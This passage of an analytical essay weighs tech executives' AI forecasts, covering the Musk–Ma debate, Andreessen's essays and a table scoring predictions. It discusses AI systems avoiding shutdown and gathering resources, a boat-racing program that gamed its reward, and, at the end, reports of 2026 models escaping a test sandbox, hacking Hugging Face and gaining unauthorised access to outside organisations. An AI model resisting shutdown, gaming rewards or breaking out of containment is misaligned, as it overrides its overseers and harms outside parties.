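| 48 hours | 4 times | 70 | 28 |
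| 72 hours | 6 times | 90 | 37 |

Ma's calculation assumes that workers receive the gains. If employers own the machines, workers may get shorter hours and lower pay. Ma could have seen this risk in the history of electricity, which also allowed factories to run all night. Some Chinese readers noticed the problem immediately. A Weibo user quoted by iFeng predicted that people would work four hours a day, three days a week, and spend the rest of the time living on the north-west wind, a Chinese expression for going hungry.

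The readers had reason to be sarcastic, because only months earlier Ma had called it a privilege to work "996", from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week (the 72-hour week in the table). Bloomberg's *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba's Jack Ma Sound Grounded* called the new remark a seeming reversal. Ma could have meant that long hours were right for now and short ones for later, but he didn't explain.

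Musk went further and said that AI would make jobs "kind of pointless". The last job would probably be writing AI software, until AI wrote its own. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, much the same in November 2023. Both men therefore expected people to work far less, and thought the remaining work would often involve dealing with other people.

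Musk and Ma agreed most warmly about falling birth rates. Musk said that if AI turned out well, the world's biggest problem in 20 years would be "population collapse", and Ma absolutely agreed. Musk reasoned that we can tell how many 20-year-olds there will be in 20 years from the number of babies born last year. Births do predict the number of young adults, but total population changes more slowly because the large generations born earlier are still alive. China's population began to fall in 2022, while the world's is still growing.

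The prediction also fits badly with what Musk said about jobs. A shrinking population is usually a problem because too few workers have to support too many old people. But Ma expected robots to look after the old, and Musk expected AI to do every job. A shortage of workers would hardly matter in that future, so Musk would need another reason to fear population decline, such as his belief that human consciousness is precious and there should be more of it.

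### What the meeting was about

*Jack Ma comments on AI era in a dialogue with Elon Musk* (2019), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported Ma's "rosy picture" of leisure and robot carers but none of Musk's warnings. Xinhua covered Musk's praise for China in a separate story, *Elon Musk says progress at Tesla Shanghai factory is 'mind-blowing'* (2019). In China Daily, *Shanghai striving to be nexus of artificial intelligence development* (He and He, 2019) gave the talk one sentence and devoted most of the rest to official plans for AI.

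Some Chinese state media played down the disagreement, but the broadcaster CGTN (2019) described it clearly and quoted Musk's guarantee that machines would surpass people "in every single way".

Western reporters paid more attention to Musk's warnings and his manner. AFP opened its report with "famous last words". The Next Web's *Elon Musk seemed unhinged ‘debating’ AI with Jack Ma* (2019) preferred Ma's concern for people alive today. Bloomberg also found Ma more reasonable, but saw Musk's presence as a signal to Washington, because President Trump had just told American companies to look for alternatives to China. An analyst quoted in *China presents leading AI achievements at WAIC 2019* (2019), from the nationalist Chinese newspaper Global Times, similarly thought the meeting showed that American companies disagreed with their government about China. Neither Musk nor Ma mentioned the trade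 war on stage.

Ma was about to retire as Alibaba's chairman, but the company had backed two of China's best-known AI firms, SenseTime and Megvii. Megvii had just applied to sell shares worth up to $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk to join China AI summit despite Trump ordering firms 'out'* (2019). Ma joked on stage that AI stood for "Alibaba Intelligence".

Tesla earned about 11 per cent of its revenue in China and was building a $5 billion factory outside Shanghai, the first car plant in China wholly owned by a foreign company. Until it opened, Tesla had to import every car it sold there. China planned to raise its tariff on American cars to 40 per cent in December, which analysts expected to cost Tesla $620 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Elon Musk visits China and averts 10% tax on car sales* (2019).

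The day after the talk, Musk met China's transport minister in Beijing, and the industry ministry exempted all of Tesla's models from a 10 per cent purchase tax. Reuters' *China to exempt Tesla cars from 10% purchase tax* (2019) reports that this could save a buyer up to 99,000 yuan, about $14,000, and that the ministry gave no reason. An analyst credited Tesla's investment in the factory and its relationships with officials. Musk had been building those relationships since well before the talk with Ma, so the talk probably made little difference to the tax. But he did tell an audience that included Chinese officials that their country's progress was astounding, and he did not repeat the call for regulation he had made to the American governors.

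## Marc Andreessen's case that AI will save the world

### What prompted the essay

When Musk asked American governors to regulate AI in 2017, few other technology executives supported him. By the spring of 2023 his rivals wanted regulation too. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". He proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw the licence of any company that broke the safety rules.

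Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Hassabis signed it, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Unlike the pause letter Musk had signed in March, the statement contained no specific demand, so the heads of AI laboratories could sign it and keep developing AI.

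Andreessen published his reply on 6 June. It was nearly 7,000 words long (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He told Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). On Aarthi and Sriram's podcast, in *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, he said that he waits to write until he is so frustrated that his head is about to explode.

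He also worried that licences of the kind Altman wanted could in practice protect OpenAI from competitors, even if Altman proposed them in good faith. A large laboratory can afford lawyers and inspections, but a startup might not be able to, and volunteers who give a model away have no income to pay for them.

### The benefits Andreessen expects

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He argues that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work, live longer and handle conflict better, and that humanity used its intelligence to get from mud huts to modern medicine. Because AI would add to that intelligence, he thinks it should improve nearly everything people use intelligence for. Every child would have an infinitely patient AI tutor, every scientist would have an AI collaborator, and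 military commanders would have AI advisers that helped them avoid the blunders that get soldiers killed.

Andreessen's argument is a good one wherever there are too few skilled people to help everyone who needs them. Most children never have a tutor because a human tutor can teach only a few at a time, whereas a program can teach millions at once. The program doesn't have to be as good as the best human tutor to help a child who would otherwise have no tutor.

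Some of the details are weaker. Andreessen writes that living standards have risen about 10,000 times in 4,000 years, but most estimates of the growth in income per person are well below 100 times. Some rewards of intelligence are also relative, since the number of top jobs is limited however clever everyone becomes. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objected that Andreessen's list of what people have achieved with their intelligence leaves out weapons. He also doubted that AI would make wars less bloody, because a government that wants to kill many people could use AI advice to do so.

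### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen sees the fear of AI as a moral panic like those that greeted electric light, cars and radio, though he concedes that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern. His examples come from Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears about new technology and so is naturally full of ones that now look silly. Some warnings were right, such as the physician Alice Hamilton's in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison the public. Governments took half a century to start removing it.

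To explain who benefits from the panic over AI, Andreessen uses a model that, according to the Independent Institute, the economist Bruce Yandle published in *Regulation* in 1983. In *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Lee illustrates the model with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed moonshine, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have won the ban, since politicians could hardly defend a law by saying it helped criminals, but the Baptists gave them a reason they could repeat in public.

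The two groups don't have to conspire or even meet. Andreessen's example is Prohibition in the 1920s, when the law ended legal alcohol sales but people still wanted to drink, and bootleggers made fortunes. He then identifies both groups in the debate over AI.

| Role | During Prohibition | In the AI debate, according to Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Baptists | Devout Christians who thought alcohol was destroying the country's morals | People who sincerely believe that AI is an existential risk, including some of its inventors |
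| Bootleggers | Sellers of illegal alcohol | Chief executives who would profit if rules kept out startups and open-source AI |
| Bootleggers who look like Baptists | No example given | Critics of AI whose universities, think tanks, campaign groups or newspapers pay them |

Andreessen attacked nearly everything Musk had said about AI since 2014, but he did not attack Musk himself. In the passage about Baptists, he links to a newspaper report on the pause letter that Musk signed. But he mentions Musk by name only to praise him for making electric cars affordable, and he told Thompson that month that Musk was the "patron saint" of the whole industry.

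The model is most useful for predicting what a law will contain. Sincere campaigners mostly care whether it passes, while companies with money at stake care about every detail. So a law meant to protect people from dangerous AI could end up mainly protecting the firms that already sell it. Andreessen believes something similar happened with banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and the same banks became much larger. They did grow, and the assets of JPMorgan Chase, the largest, rose by about 70 per cent, from about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022. But the American economy grew by about as much in cash terms, so the example shows that the law failed to shrink the banks but doesn't show that they captured it.

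Campaigns against regulation can also have Baptists and bootleggers. In *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist who served in several American administrations, including deregulatory ones, calls the pattern universal and finds that which moral arguments win depends on who is in power. Some opponents of AI regulation sincerely believe that AI will cure diseases, and others will make money if nobody regulates it. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, could fit either role.

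### Whether a machine can want anything

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" because it treats a machine as something that could want to kill. He argues that animals and people fight because evolution rewarded those who fought well, while AI is mathematics and code with no such evolutionary history. He thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he said that a machine has no inherent drive for conquest and contains only "what we design into it".

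Andreessen is right that nothing about a computer makes it want territory, and that films about vengeful robots are a poor guide to AI. Musk had made that sort of mistake in Shanghai when he imagined a computer losing patience with people.

A thing can be dangerous without being alive or wishing anyone harm. A heat-seeking missile follows an aircraft through its turns without any feelings about the pilot. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, joked that Andreessen deserved a prize for fitting so many questionable assumptions into one short sentence about AI not being alive.

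Safety depends on whether a system keeps choosing actions that lead to some result and finds another way when something blocks it. Engineers build such systems on purpose. They adjust a neural network's numbers until it scores well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it can learn to pursue something they didn't intend. In one harmless case, OpenAI's boat-racing program went round in circles for points instead of finishing the race.

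A far more capable system with a long task can't finish it if someone switches it off or takes away its computers. Avoiding shutdown and gathering resources would therefore help with almost any task, and a good enough planner might work this out without any inherited urge to survive. Bostrom had made this argument in 2014, and Andreessen's point about evolution doesn't answer it, because the danger comes from planning. The argument doesn't prove that AI will behave this way, since engineers may learn to build systems that accept being switched off. Comparing AI to a toaster doesn't settle whether they can, which has to be tested by experiment.

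Thompson asked Andreessen about the best-known version of the story, in which a machine turns the world into paperclips. Andreessen thought the story contradicted itself because the machine has to be brilliant enough to escape every control, build its own power stations and manipulate people, yet so stupid that it thinks only paperclips matter. The story relies on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Andreessen said anyone could already disprove this thesis by having a moral argument with a chatbot, because chatbots reason about ethics very well.

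His reply has some force, because early versions of the story often featured a machine that took its orders too literally, and chatbots are fairly good at working out what people mean. But understanding a moral argument is different from acting on it. A fraudster can pass an ethics exam, and knowing what honest people expect may help him deceive them.

Thompson noticed that Andreessen seemed to rely on orthogonality too, since he expected machines to be smarter than people yet have no will of their own. Andreessen answered by comparing his opponents' theory to Marxism. He told Aarthi and Sriram that having sophisticated intentions "is not the same thing as having sophisticated capabilities", which is very nearly the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence doesn't come with intentions, it needn't come with good ones, and a capable machine will pursue whatever goals its training produced.

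Jacobs found a similar problem in the essay itself. Andreessen describes the AI tutor as infinitely compassionate and says it offers a machine version of "infinite love", but a few pages later he says AI is only code and wants nothing. He could say that the child only needs a tutor that behaves as a loving teacher would. But the same standard would apply to his opponents' fear, which requires only that a machine behave as an enemy would.

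Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific because nobody has offered a testable hypothesis. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said much the same in 2018. When Thompson asked what would disprove his own view, Andreessen asked whether today's systems were seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of the Earth. Nobody had claimed that the chatbots of 2023 could do that. Pressed further, he said he would change his mind if an AI began to do devious things on its own initiative, such as building its own chip factories or hiring someone to kill him.

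Andreessen deserves credit for naming real tests, but an AI that could build chip factories in secret might be too powerful to stop by the time anyone found out. He would rather engineers built each system, tested it and contained whatever risks they found, as they have with earlier inventions. Musk had told the governors that this approach might not work for AI because it depends on people surviving the first serious failure.

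### Whether motives settle the question

Andreessen writes that he wouldn't normally question his opponents' motives, although he has already called some of them venal. He suspects that scientists who build AI and then warn about it are boasting about how important their work is, as John von Neumann suggested Robert Oppenheimer was doing when he expressed remorse over the atomic bomb. He says that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and compares the movement around AI risk to a cult awaiting the apocalypse.

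Andreessen's portrayal of AI's critics had some basis. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. But Altman had called for licensing, and the signatories of the one-sentence statement hadn't called for force. Jacobs complained that Andreessen treated Yudkowsky's views as typical of AI's critics, when few critics were so extreme.

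None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, since people can profit from warning about a real danger. Jacobs made the point well because he wasn't on the other side. He could see no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" didn't answer the question.

Motives matter when people can't judge an argument for themselves and have to decide whom to trust, as most senators do. To help them decide, Andreessen needed to allow for an expert who is honest and right, but he hardly did. In the essay, people who warn for free are naive or in a cult, people paid to warn are bootleggers, and people who build AI are showing off. Hinton had stopped building it and given up his job at Google, so showing off is an unlikely motive for his warnings.

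Andreessen gave Thompson a better reason to discount the inventors. He said that brilliant people often have terrible judgement outside their own field, and that nuclear physicists had been catastrophically wrong about how nuclear power would affect society. Thompson asked why anyone should then listen to the inventor of a web browser. Andreessen replied that he was only one voice among many and that, unlike the doomsayers, he favoured humility and going one step at a time. Thompson pointed out that Andreessen was less modest about the benefits. How AI will change politics is outside Hinton's field, but whether engineers can control a neural network is much closer to it, so Andreessen's objection applies to only part of what Hinton was saying.

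In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tries to explain why a man as intelligent as Andreessen argued so badly. He suggests that Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had recommended the essay in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023), think public debate is too crude to allow for exceptions. On this theory, society has a single dial for more or less progress. Anyone who warns about AI also turns it down for housing, energy and medicine, so it is better to support progress everywhere without worrying whether each argument is sound.

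Mowshowitz shares most of their enthusiasm and says he would turn such a dial all the way up. But he objects to using arguments "as soldiers", because people need to get the details right to survive a dangerous technology. His theory is generous to Andreessen, but it is a guess about motives. Andreessen told Thompson simply that he thought the doomers were speculating.

### The other four risks

After discussing whether AI will kill people, the essay turns to speech. Andreessen says that people who talk of "AI alignment" want to control what AI may say, and that rules against a few terrible statements always grow into wider censorship. He reverses the history of the term, since researchers who feared superintelligence were using "alignment" years earlier to mean getting a machine to do what its makers intend, and others borrowed it later.

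His warning about power is more serious. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides how it may behave will have enormous influence. OpenAI's founders had expressed a similar fear when they wrote of an AGI dictatorship. But if AI will control everything, it is hardly an ordinary program, and people have more reason to worry about whether anyone can control it.

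Andreessen begins his argument about jobs with the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers. Wages rise too, because employers compete for workers whose tools have made them more productive. This account fits the past two centuries fairly well.

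He then applies the same reasoning to machines that can do all human work. Prices would fall almost to zero, people would want new things, and businesses would hire both people and AI to make them. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. His reasoning explains why output would grow, but not why anyone would pay a person. If AI can do an accountant's daily work for $5, no employer has a reason to pay an accountant much more than that, and changing careers won't help if AI can do every new job as cheaply.

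Most prices would fall, but rent might not, because machines can't make more land. People could also earn more if computers were scarce and were more useful for work other than accounting. So the outcome depends on how scarce the machines are. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from more than 20 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, even though the economy was growing and there were still plenty of goods to move.

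Andreessen answers the fear of inequality by pointing out that a company makes the most money by selling to everybody. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models, making Musk the richest man in the world. The example shows that customers gain from competition, but also that a product can reach millions of people and still concentrate wealth.

The only risk on the list he accepts is that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thinks existing laws cover nearly everything they might do, and he wants governments and companies to use AI for defence, for example by adding cryptographic signatures to genuine videos so viewers can spot fakes. This approach could work for forgery, but it is less reassuring for biological weapons, because prison may not deter someone who is willing to die, and prosecuting an attacker can't undo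 an epidemic.

Andreessen rejects restrictions on AI itself, arguing that it is "math and code", not a rare material like plutonium, so only a world tyranny could suppress it. Yet he joked to Thompson about a hostile baby AGI that can't conquer the world because Nvidia has run out of chips. The most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and a government could monitor those factories without seizing everyone's computer. Andreessen even told Thompson that it would be fair enough to keep advanced chips from China if possible, though he doubted that this could work for long.

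### China and the five-point plan

Andreessen most fears that China will win the race for AI and export a system for controlling populations. He borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose," and offers a five-part plan.

- Large AI companies may build as fast as they can, but may not get governments to protect them from competition.
- Startups may do the same, with neither obstacles nor help from the government.
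- Open-source AI faces no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments work with companies to use AI for defence, and against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
- The United States and its allies use all their resources to make Western AI dominant everywhere, including inside China.

Thompson asked whether open-sourcing AI was compatible with beating China. Andreessen thought it made no difference, because Chinese spies had penetrated American laboratories so thoroughly that China was probably getting "a nightly update on everything anyway". If he was right, open source would give China little it didn't already have, but American laboratories also couldn't stay ahead by building faster, because China would copy every advance overnight. Racing would speed up both countries. Andreessen could reply that a country also wins by using AI across its economy, which the essay recommends too. That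 would be a reason to adopt AI quickly, but a weaker reason to build more powerful systems without restrictions.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published a second essay of about 5,000 words, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Fortune (2023) described it as taking the themes of the first "to new extremes". Andreessen defends growth, free markets and technology in general, and claims that technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused. Most of the text is a list of beliefs, and he argues for few of them at any length.

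| Subject | June essay | October manifesto |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A belief that he tries to refute | The first name he gives to a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" |
| Opponents | Baptists, bootleggers and cultists | Bad ideas, and the people those ideas have "captured" |
| Criminal use of AI | A real risk that calls for defences | No separate discussion |
| Slowing AI down | Gives up benefits and helps China | Causes deaths that amount to murder |
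| Foreign rivals | China is the greatest danger | Autocracies will beat democracies with weak technology |

Andreessen says his enemies are ideas, not bad people, which is gentler than calling opponents venal. But his list of enemies includes "risk management" and "tech ethics" alongside existential risk, so it could cover the work of an engineer who tests a chatbot for dangerous behaviour. In June he had said that engineers should identify and contain the risks of each system, which seems hard to do without managing risk.

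The claim about murder is the sharpest change. Andreessen reasons that AI could prevent deaths from disease and car crashes, so anyone who delays it is responsible for those deaths. Zuckerberg made a milder version of this argument against Musk in 2017. But by Andreessen's reasoning, deaths caused by haste should also count as murder. Comparing the two again depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce the risk, and Andreessen doesn't estimate either.

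He also makes a new argument about inequality, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep about 2 per cent of the value of their inventions and everyone else gets the rest. At that rate, a technology worth $10 trillion a year would bring its owners $200 billion a year. But the 2 per cent is an average over past inventions, many of which competitors could copy. A company that alone owned AGI might keep much more, as Musk argued when he sued OpenAI.

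Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes BasedBeffJezos, the online name of a founder of effective accelerationism. Scott Alexander had grouped that movement with Page. But Andreessen did not share the view Musk attributed to Page. He wrote that machines work for people and that people would always be "the masters of technology". He wanted the human population to grow to 50 billion or more.

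Even sympathetic readers thought the manifesto overstated its case. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Andreessen would have made a powerful case for the risks of slowing innovation if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) faulted him for belittling evidence that technologies had done social and economic harm.

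### What Andreessen has said since

Andreessen still holds this view. On 1 January 2026 his firm re-released *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation defending the manifesto. According to the firm's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in May that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive despite growing public fear of automation and surveillance. He still described AI as adding to people's abilities more than replacing them.

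His emphasis has moved towards the speed of change. In April his firm, a16z, published *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). According to its summary, he said that utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because eight billion people with messy lives will take time to adapt. In June he discussed productivity and industrial policy at a Washington research institute. According to the account of that talk in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed regulation, policy and infrastructure for many of the biggest barriers to progress. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

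This argument is more modest than the one about toasters, and experience supports it, since hospitals and schools do change slowly. But it applies to the benefits as much as to the dangers. School boards and teachers' contracts can delay a tutor for every child, whereas the catastrophe Bostrom described could begin in a single laboratory, before most of the world's eight billion people had adopted AI.

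## How the executives' predictions fared

By December 2026, the deadlines for most of the executives' dated predictions had passed. Their predictions about what AI would be able to do are now fairly easy to score, but those about whether it would cause a catastrophe are much harder, because a danger can exist for years without hurting anyone.

The most precise forecasts come from private emails. In public the executives tended to say "soon" or "never", but OpenAI's founders sent one another predictions with deadlines, in emails reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

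| Speaker | Date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | November 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | No such event by November 2024; AI agents broke out of tests in 2026 |
| Zuckerberg | January 2016 | Danger from AI is far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence | A pandemic came first; "far-fetched" can't be scored |
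| Musk | February 2016 | DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" will probably pass 10% in two to three years | DeepMind had not done it by 2019, which doesn't refute a 10% chance |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | Robotics "completely solved" within three years | Wrong, and still unsolved |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem within three years | Right about the ability, about six years early |
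| Sutskever | July 2017 | AI consistently wins programming contests within three years | Right about the ability, about five years early |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | Convincing chatbots within three years, but none that passes the Turing test | Nearly right |
| Sutskever | July 2017 | AGI needs less than $10 billion of hardware | Undecided |
| Brockman | January 2018 | OpenAI on course to solve safety "in broad strokes" within three years | Wrong |
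| Musk | December 2018 | 0% chance that OpenAI will matter beside Google without dramatic change | OpenAI matters, but it did change |
| Ma | August 2019 | People can't make anything smarter than themselves | Wrong for many intellectual tasks, unsettled for intelligence as a whole |
| Musk | August 2019 | Machines will soon surpass people "in every single way" | Not yet, and he gave no date |
| Andreessen | June 2023 | AI has no goals, people control it, and it won't decide to kill | AI agents escaped control in 2026; none is known to have decided to kill |

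### Sutskever's three years

Sutskever's predictions were furthest off on robotics. On 20 July 2017 he told Musk that OpenAI's software could solve a Rubik's cube with a simulated hand, and that a physical robot would do the same in September. OpenAI showed a real hand solving the cube in October 2019, two years late, and it failed on most of the hardest scrambles. A simulation can provide thousands of years of practice in a few months, but it slightly misrepresents the friction, worn parts and slippery plastic that a real hand has to cope with. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but no robot can do the range of manual work that a builder or a nurse does.

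His forecasts for the following weeks were just as mixed. He wrote that OpenAI's program was on track to beat every human at one-on-one Dota 2 within a month, and it beat the top players three weeks later. He also wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that a neural network misidentifies them. Researchers were still defeating new defenses against them years later. Attackers can keep inventing ways to fool an image classifier, whereas Dota has fixed rules and a final score.

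How to judge Sutskever's forecast about theorems depends on what counts as AI. In 1996 a program that searched systematically through logical steps proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about 60 years. If that program counts as AI, Sutskever was predicting something that had already happened, so he presumably meant a system that learns. No such system had proved a famous conjecture by July 2020. By autumn 2026, AI systems had settled open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

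An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest in September 2025, which no human team managed. Chatbots came closest to his schedule. OpenAI released GPT-3 a month before his deadline, and it could write a convincing page, though it often failed to keep track of a conversation. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he hoped for short stories and "a good dialogue bot" in 2019. GPT-2 wrote passable short stories in February 2019, but most people would say the good dialogue bot didn't arrive until ChatGPT in November 2022.

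Chatbots, programming and mathematics each took roughly two to three times as long as Sutskever expected, a large error for anyone planning a budget. But he predicted all three when many experts considered such predictions premature, and people who dismissed his list would have been more wrong than he was by 2026.

He was less successful in predicting how AI would get there. He expected the breakthrough to come from programs competing with one another in a simulated world, and Brockman still called this the "credible path" in January 2018. Large language models, which learn first from text that people have written, turned out to be the faster route. In a February 2016 email, Sutskever told Musk that the field was "doing pretty badly with language right now" and that large clusters of computers mattered less than new ideas. By July 2017 he had changed his mind and put hardware at the centre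 of his plan, which was probably the most valuable judgement in any of the emails.

### AGI for $10 billion

Sutskever based his plan partly on a forecast that hardware for neural networks would become ten times faster every year for four to five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster overall. Nvidia's leading chip could do about 125 trillion of the relevant operations per second in 2017, and the one it announced in 2022 could do about 990 trillion, or eight times as many. Laboratories made up much of the difference by buying more chips, so they needed far more money than he had expected.

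It is still unclear whether AGI needs less than $10 billion of hardware, as Sutskever predicted, partly because people disagree about which hardware to count. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's 2022 chips, at roughly $30,000 each, would cost about $3 billion before buildings and electricity, so one laboratory could train a very large model within his limit. But in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. If AGI requires anything like that, his limit was too low by a factor of about 50.

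The executives also disagree about what AGI is. The draft charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 described systems that outperform humans at "most economically-valuable creative work", but the published version dropped the word "creative". AI in late 2026 is much closer to meeting the draft definition than the published one, since much valuable work is physical.

Sutskever thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing AGI if it used the right algorithm, which he thought would take another two to four years to find. That puts his earliest date for AGI between 2023 and 2025. Brockman was less specific, writing in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. That period hasn't ended.

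### Musk's odds on his rivals

Musk's forecast about DeepMind is hard to score because it was a probability. One common method takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and squares it:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)².

DeepMind had not built a general machine intelligence by February 2019. Musk's forecast of 10 per cent therefore gets a penalty of 0.01, which is worse than the 0.0001 for a forecast of 1 per cent but much better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. Events with a 10 per cent chance usually don't happen, so one case can't show whether 10 per cent was a sensible figure.

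People closer to the work expected it to take longer. At a New York University symposium a month earlier, Hassabis defined human-level AI as a system that could do everything humans can, but better, and hoped for major progress "within decades", according to Future of Life Institute (2016). Musk thought that getting a machine to grasp concepts "doesn't sound super hard". Sutskever replied the same morning that AI would also have to learn without labelled examples, apply old lessons to new problems and keep learning throughout its life. Musk was probably overestimating DeepMind, as he preferred to do with competitors.

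Musk's later forecast about OpenAI can't strictly be tested, although it looks like the worst in the table. He gave OpenAI no chance "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and OpenAI then changed both. It set up its capped-profit company three months later and took its first billion dollars from Microsoft that summer. OpenAI (2024) published the forecast to show that he had given up on the laboratory before suing it.

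Musk also wrote in the email that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was right that the laboratory couldn't compete on donations, but he overestimated how much it needed at once. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, committed $3 billion from 2019 to the end of 2022, an average of $750 million a year. With that money, OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT and alarmed Google.

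Musk was also wrong that only Tesla could hope to keep up with Google, though he ended his email with "I really hope I'm wrong." Karpathy's plan assumed that Tesla could have working self-driving cars in two to three years, but in early 2021 a Tesla still needed a driver watching the road. In September 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI as fierce competitors at the front of the field.

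### Whether machines have surpassed people

Ma said that people could never make anything smarter than themselves. A single clear counterexample would refute him, but no number of failed attempts could prove him right. In the same conversation, Musk said that people would "soon" be "far surpassed in every single way". Events could prove him right, but because he gave no date, he can always say that it hasn't happened yet.

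Musk's more modest claim was more accurate. TechNode (2019) quotes him as saying that people beat computers in a "smaller and smaller corner of intellectual pursuits" every year. That describes the next seven years well. In 2019 people were still better than computers at writing an essay, fixing an unfamiliar program and proving a new theorem.

Ma's reason for his claim has failed, because AI systems have now proved theorems that no person, including the systems' builders, had managed to prove. He could still say that a theorem prover is clever but not wise. Nobody has a test for wisdom, so this part of his view can be neither refuted nor supported.

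In 2016, Zuckerberg remarked on how little anyone understood intelligence, which TechRadar took as a reason not to worry yet. His remark is still largely true, but it was a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

### Musk's ten-year limit

Musk wrote his most alarming forecast on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, under an article by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had "no idea how fast" AI was moving. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reports that he meant the comment to be private and that the site published it after a misunderstanding. It soon disappeared, but his spokespeople confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

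If Musk meant that something seriously dangerous would happen by November 2024, he was wrong. AI had done harm by then, including deaths in cars with self-driving technology, but he had said he wasn't referring to narrow AI. If he meant only that there would be a risk by then, no event could prove him wrong. Byron Reese, a sceptic who discussed the comment in Entrepreneur, believed that the kind of AI seen in films was at least a century away. Musk's date looks closer than Reese's, though both were poor.

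The escape scenario Musk mentioned has held up better than his date. In the longer text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, he wrote that the leading companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from "escaping into the Internet". In July 2026, 20 months after his ten-year timeframe ended, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had done something similar, though neither was a superintelligence.

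### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep programs away from other computers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the models escaped to the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had identified it as a possible source of material for completing their test. OpenAI called this the first known autonomous AI cyber attack.

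In another incident that summer, a recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

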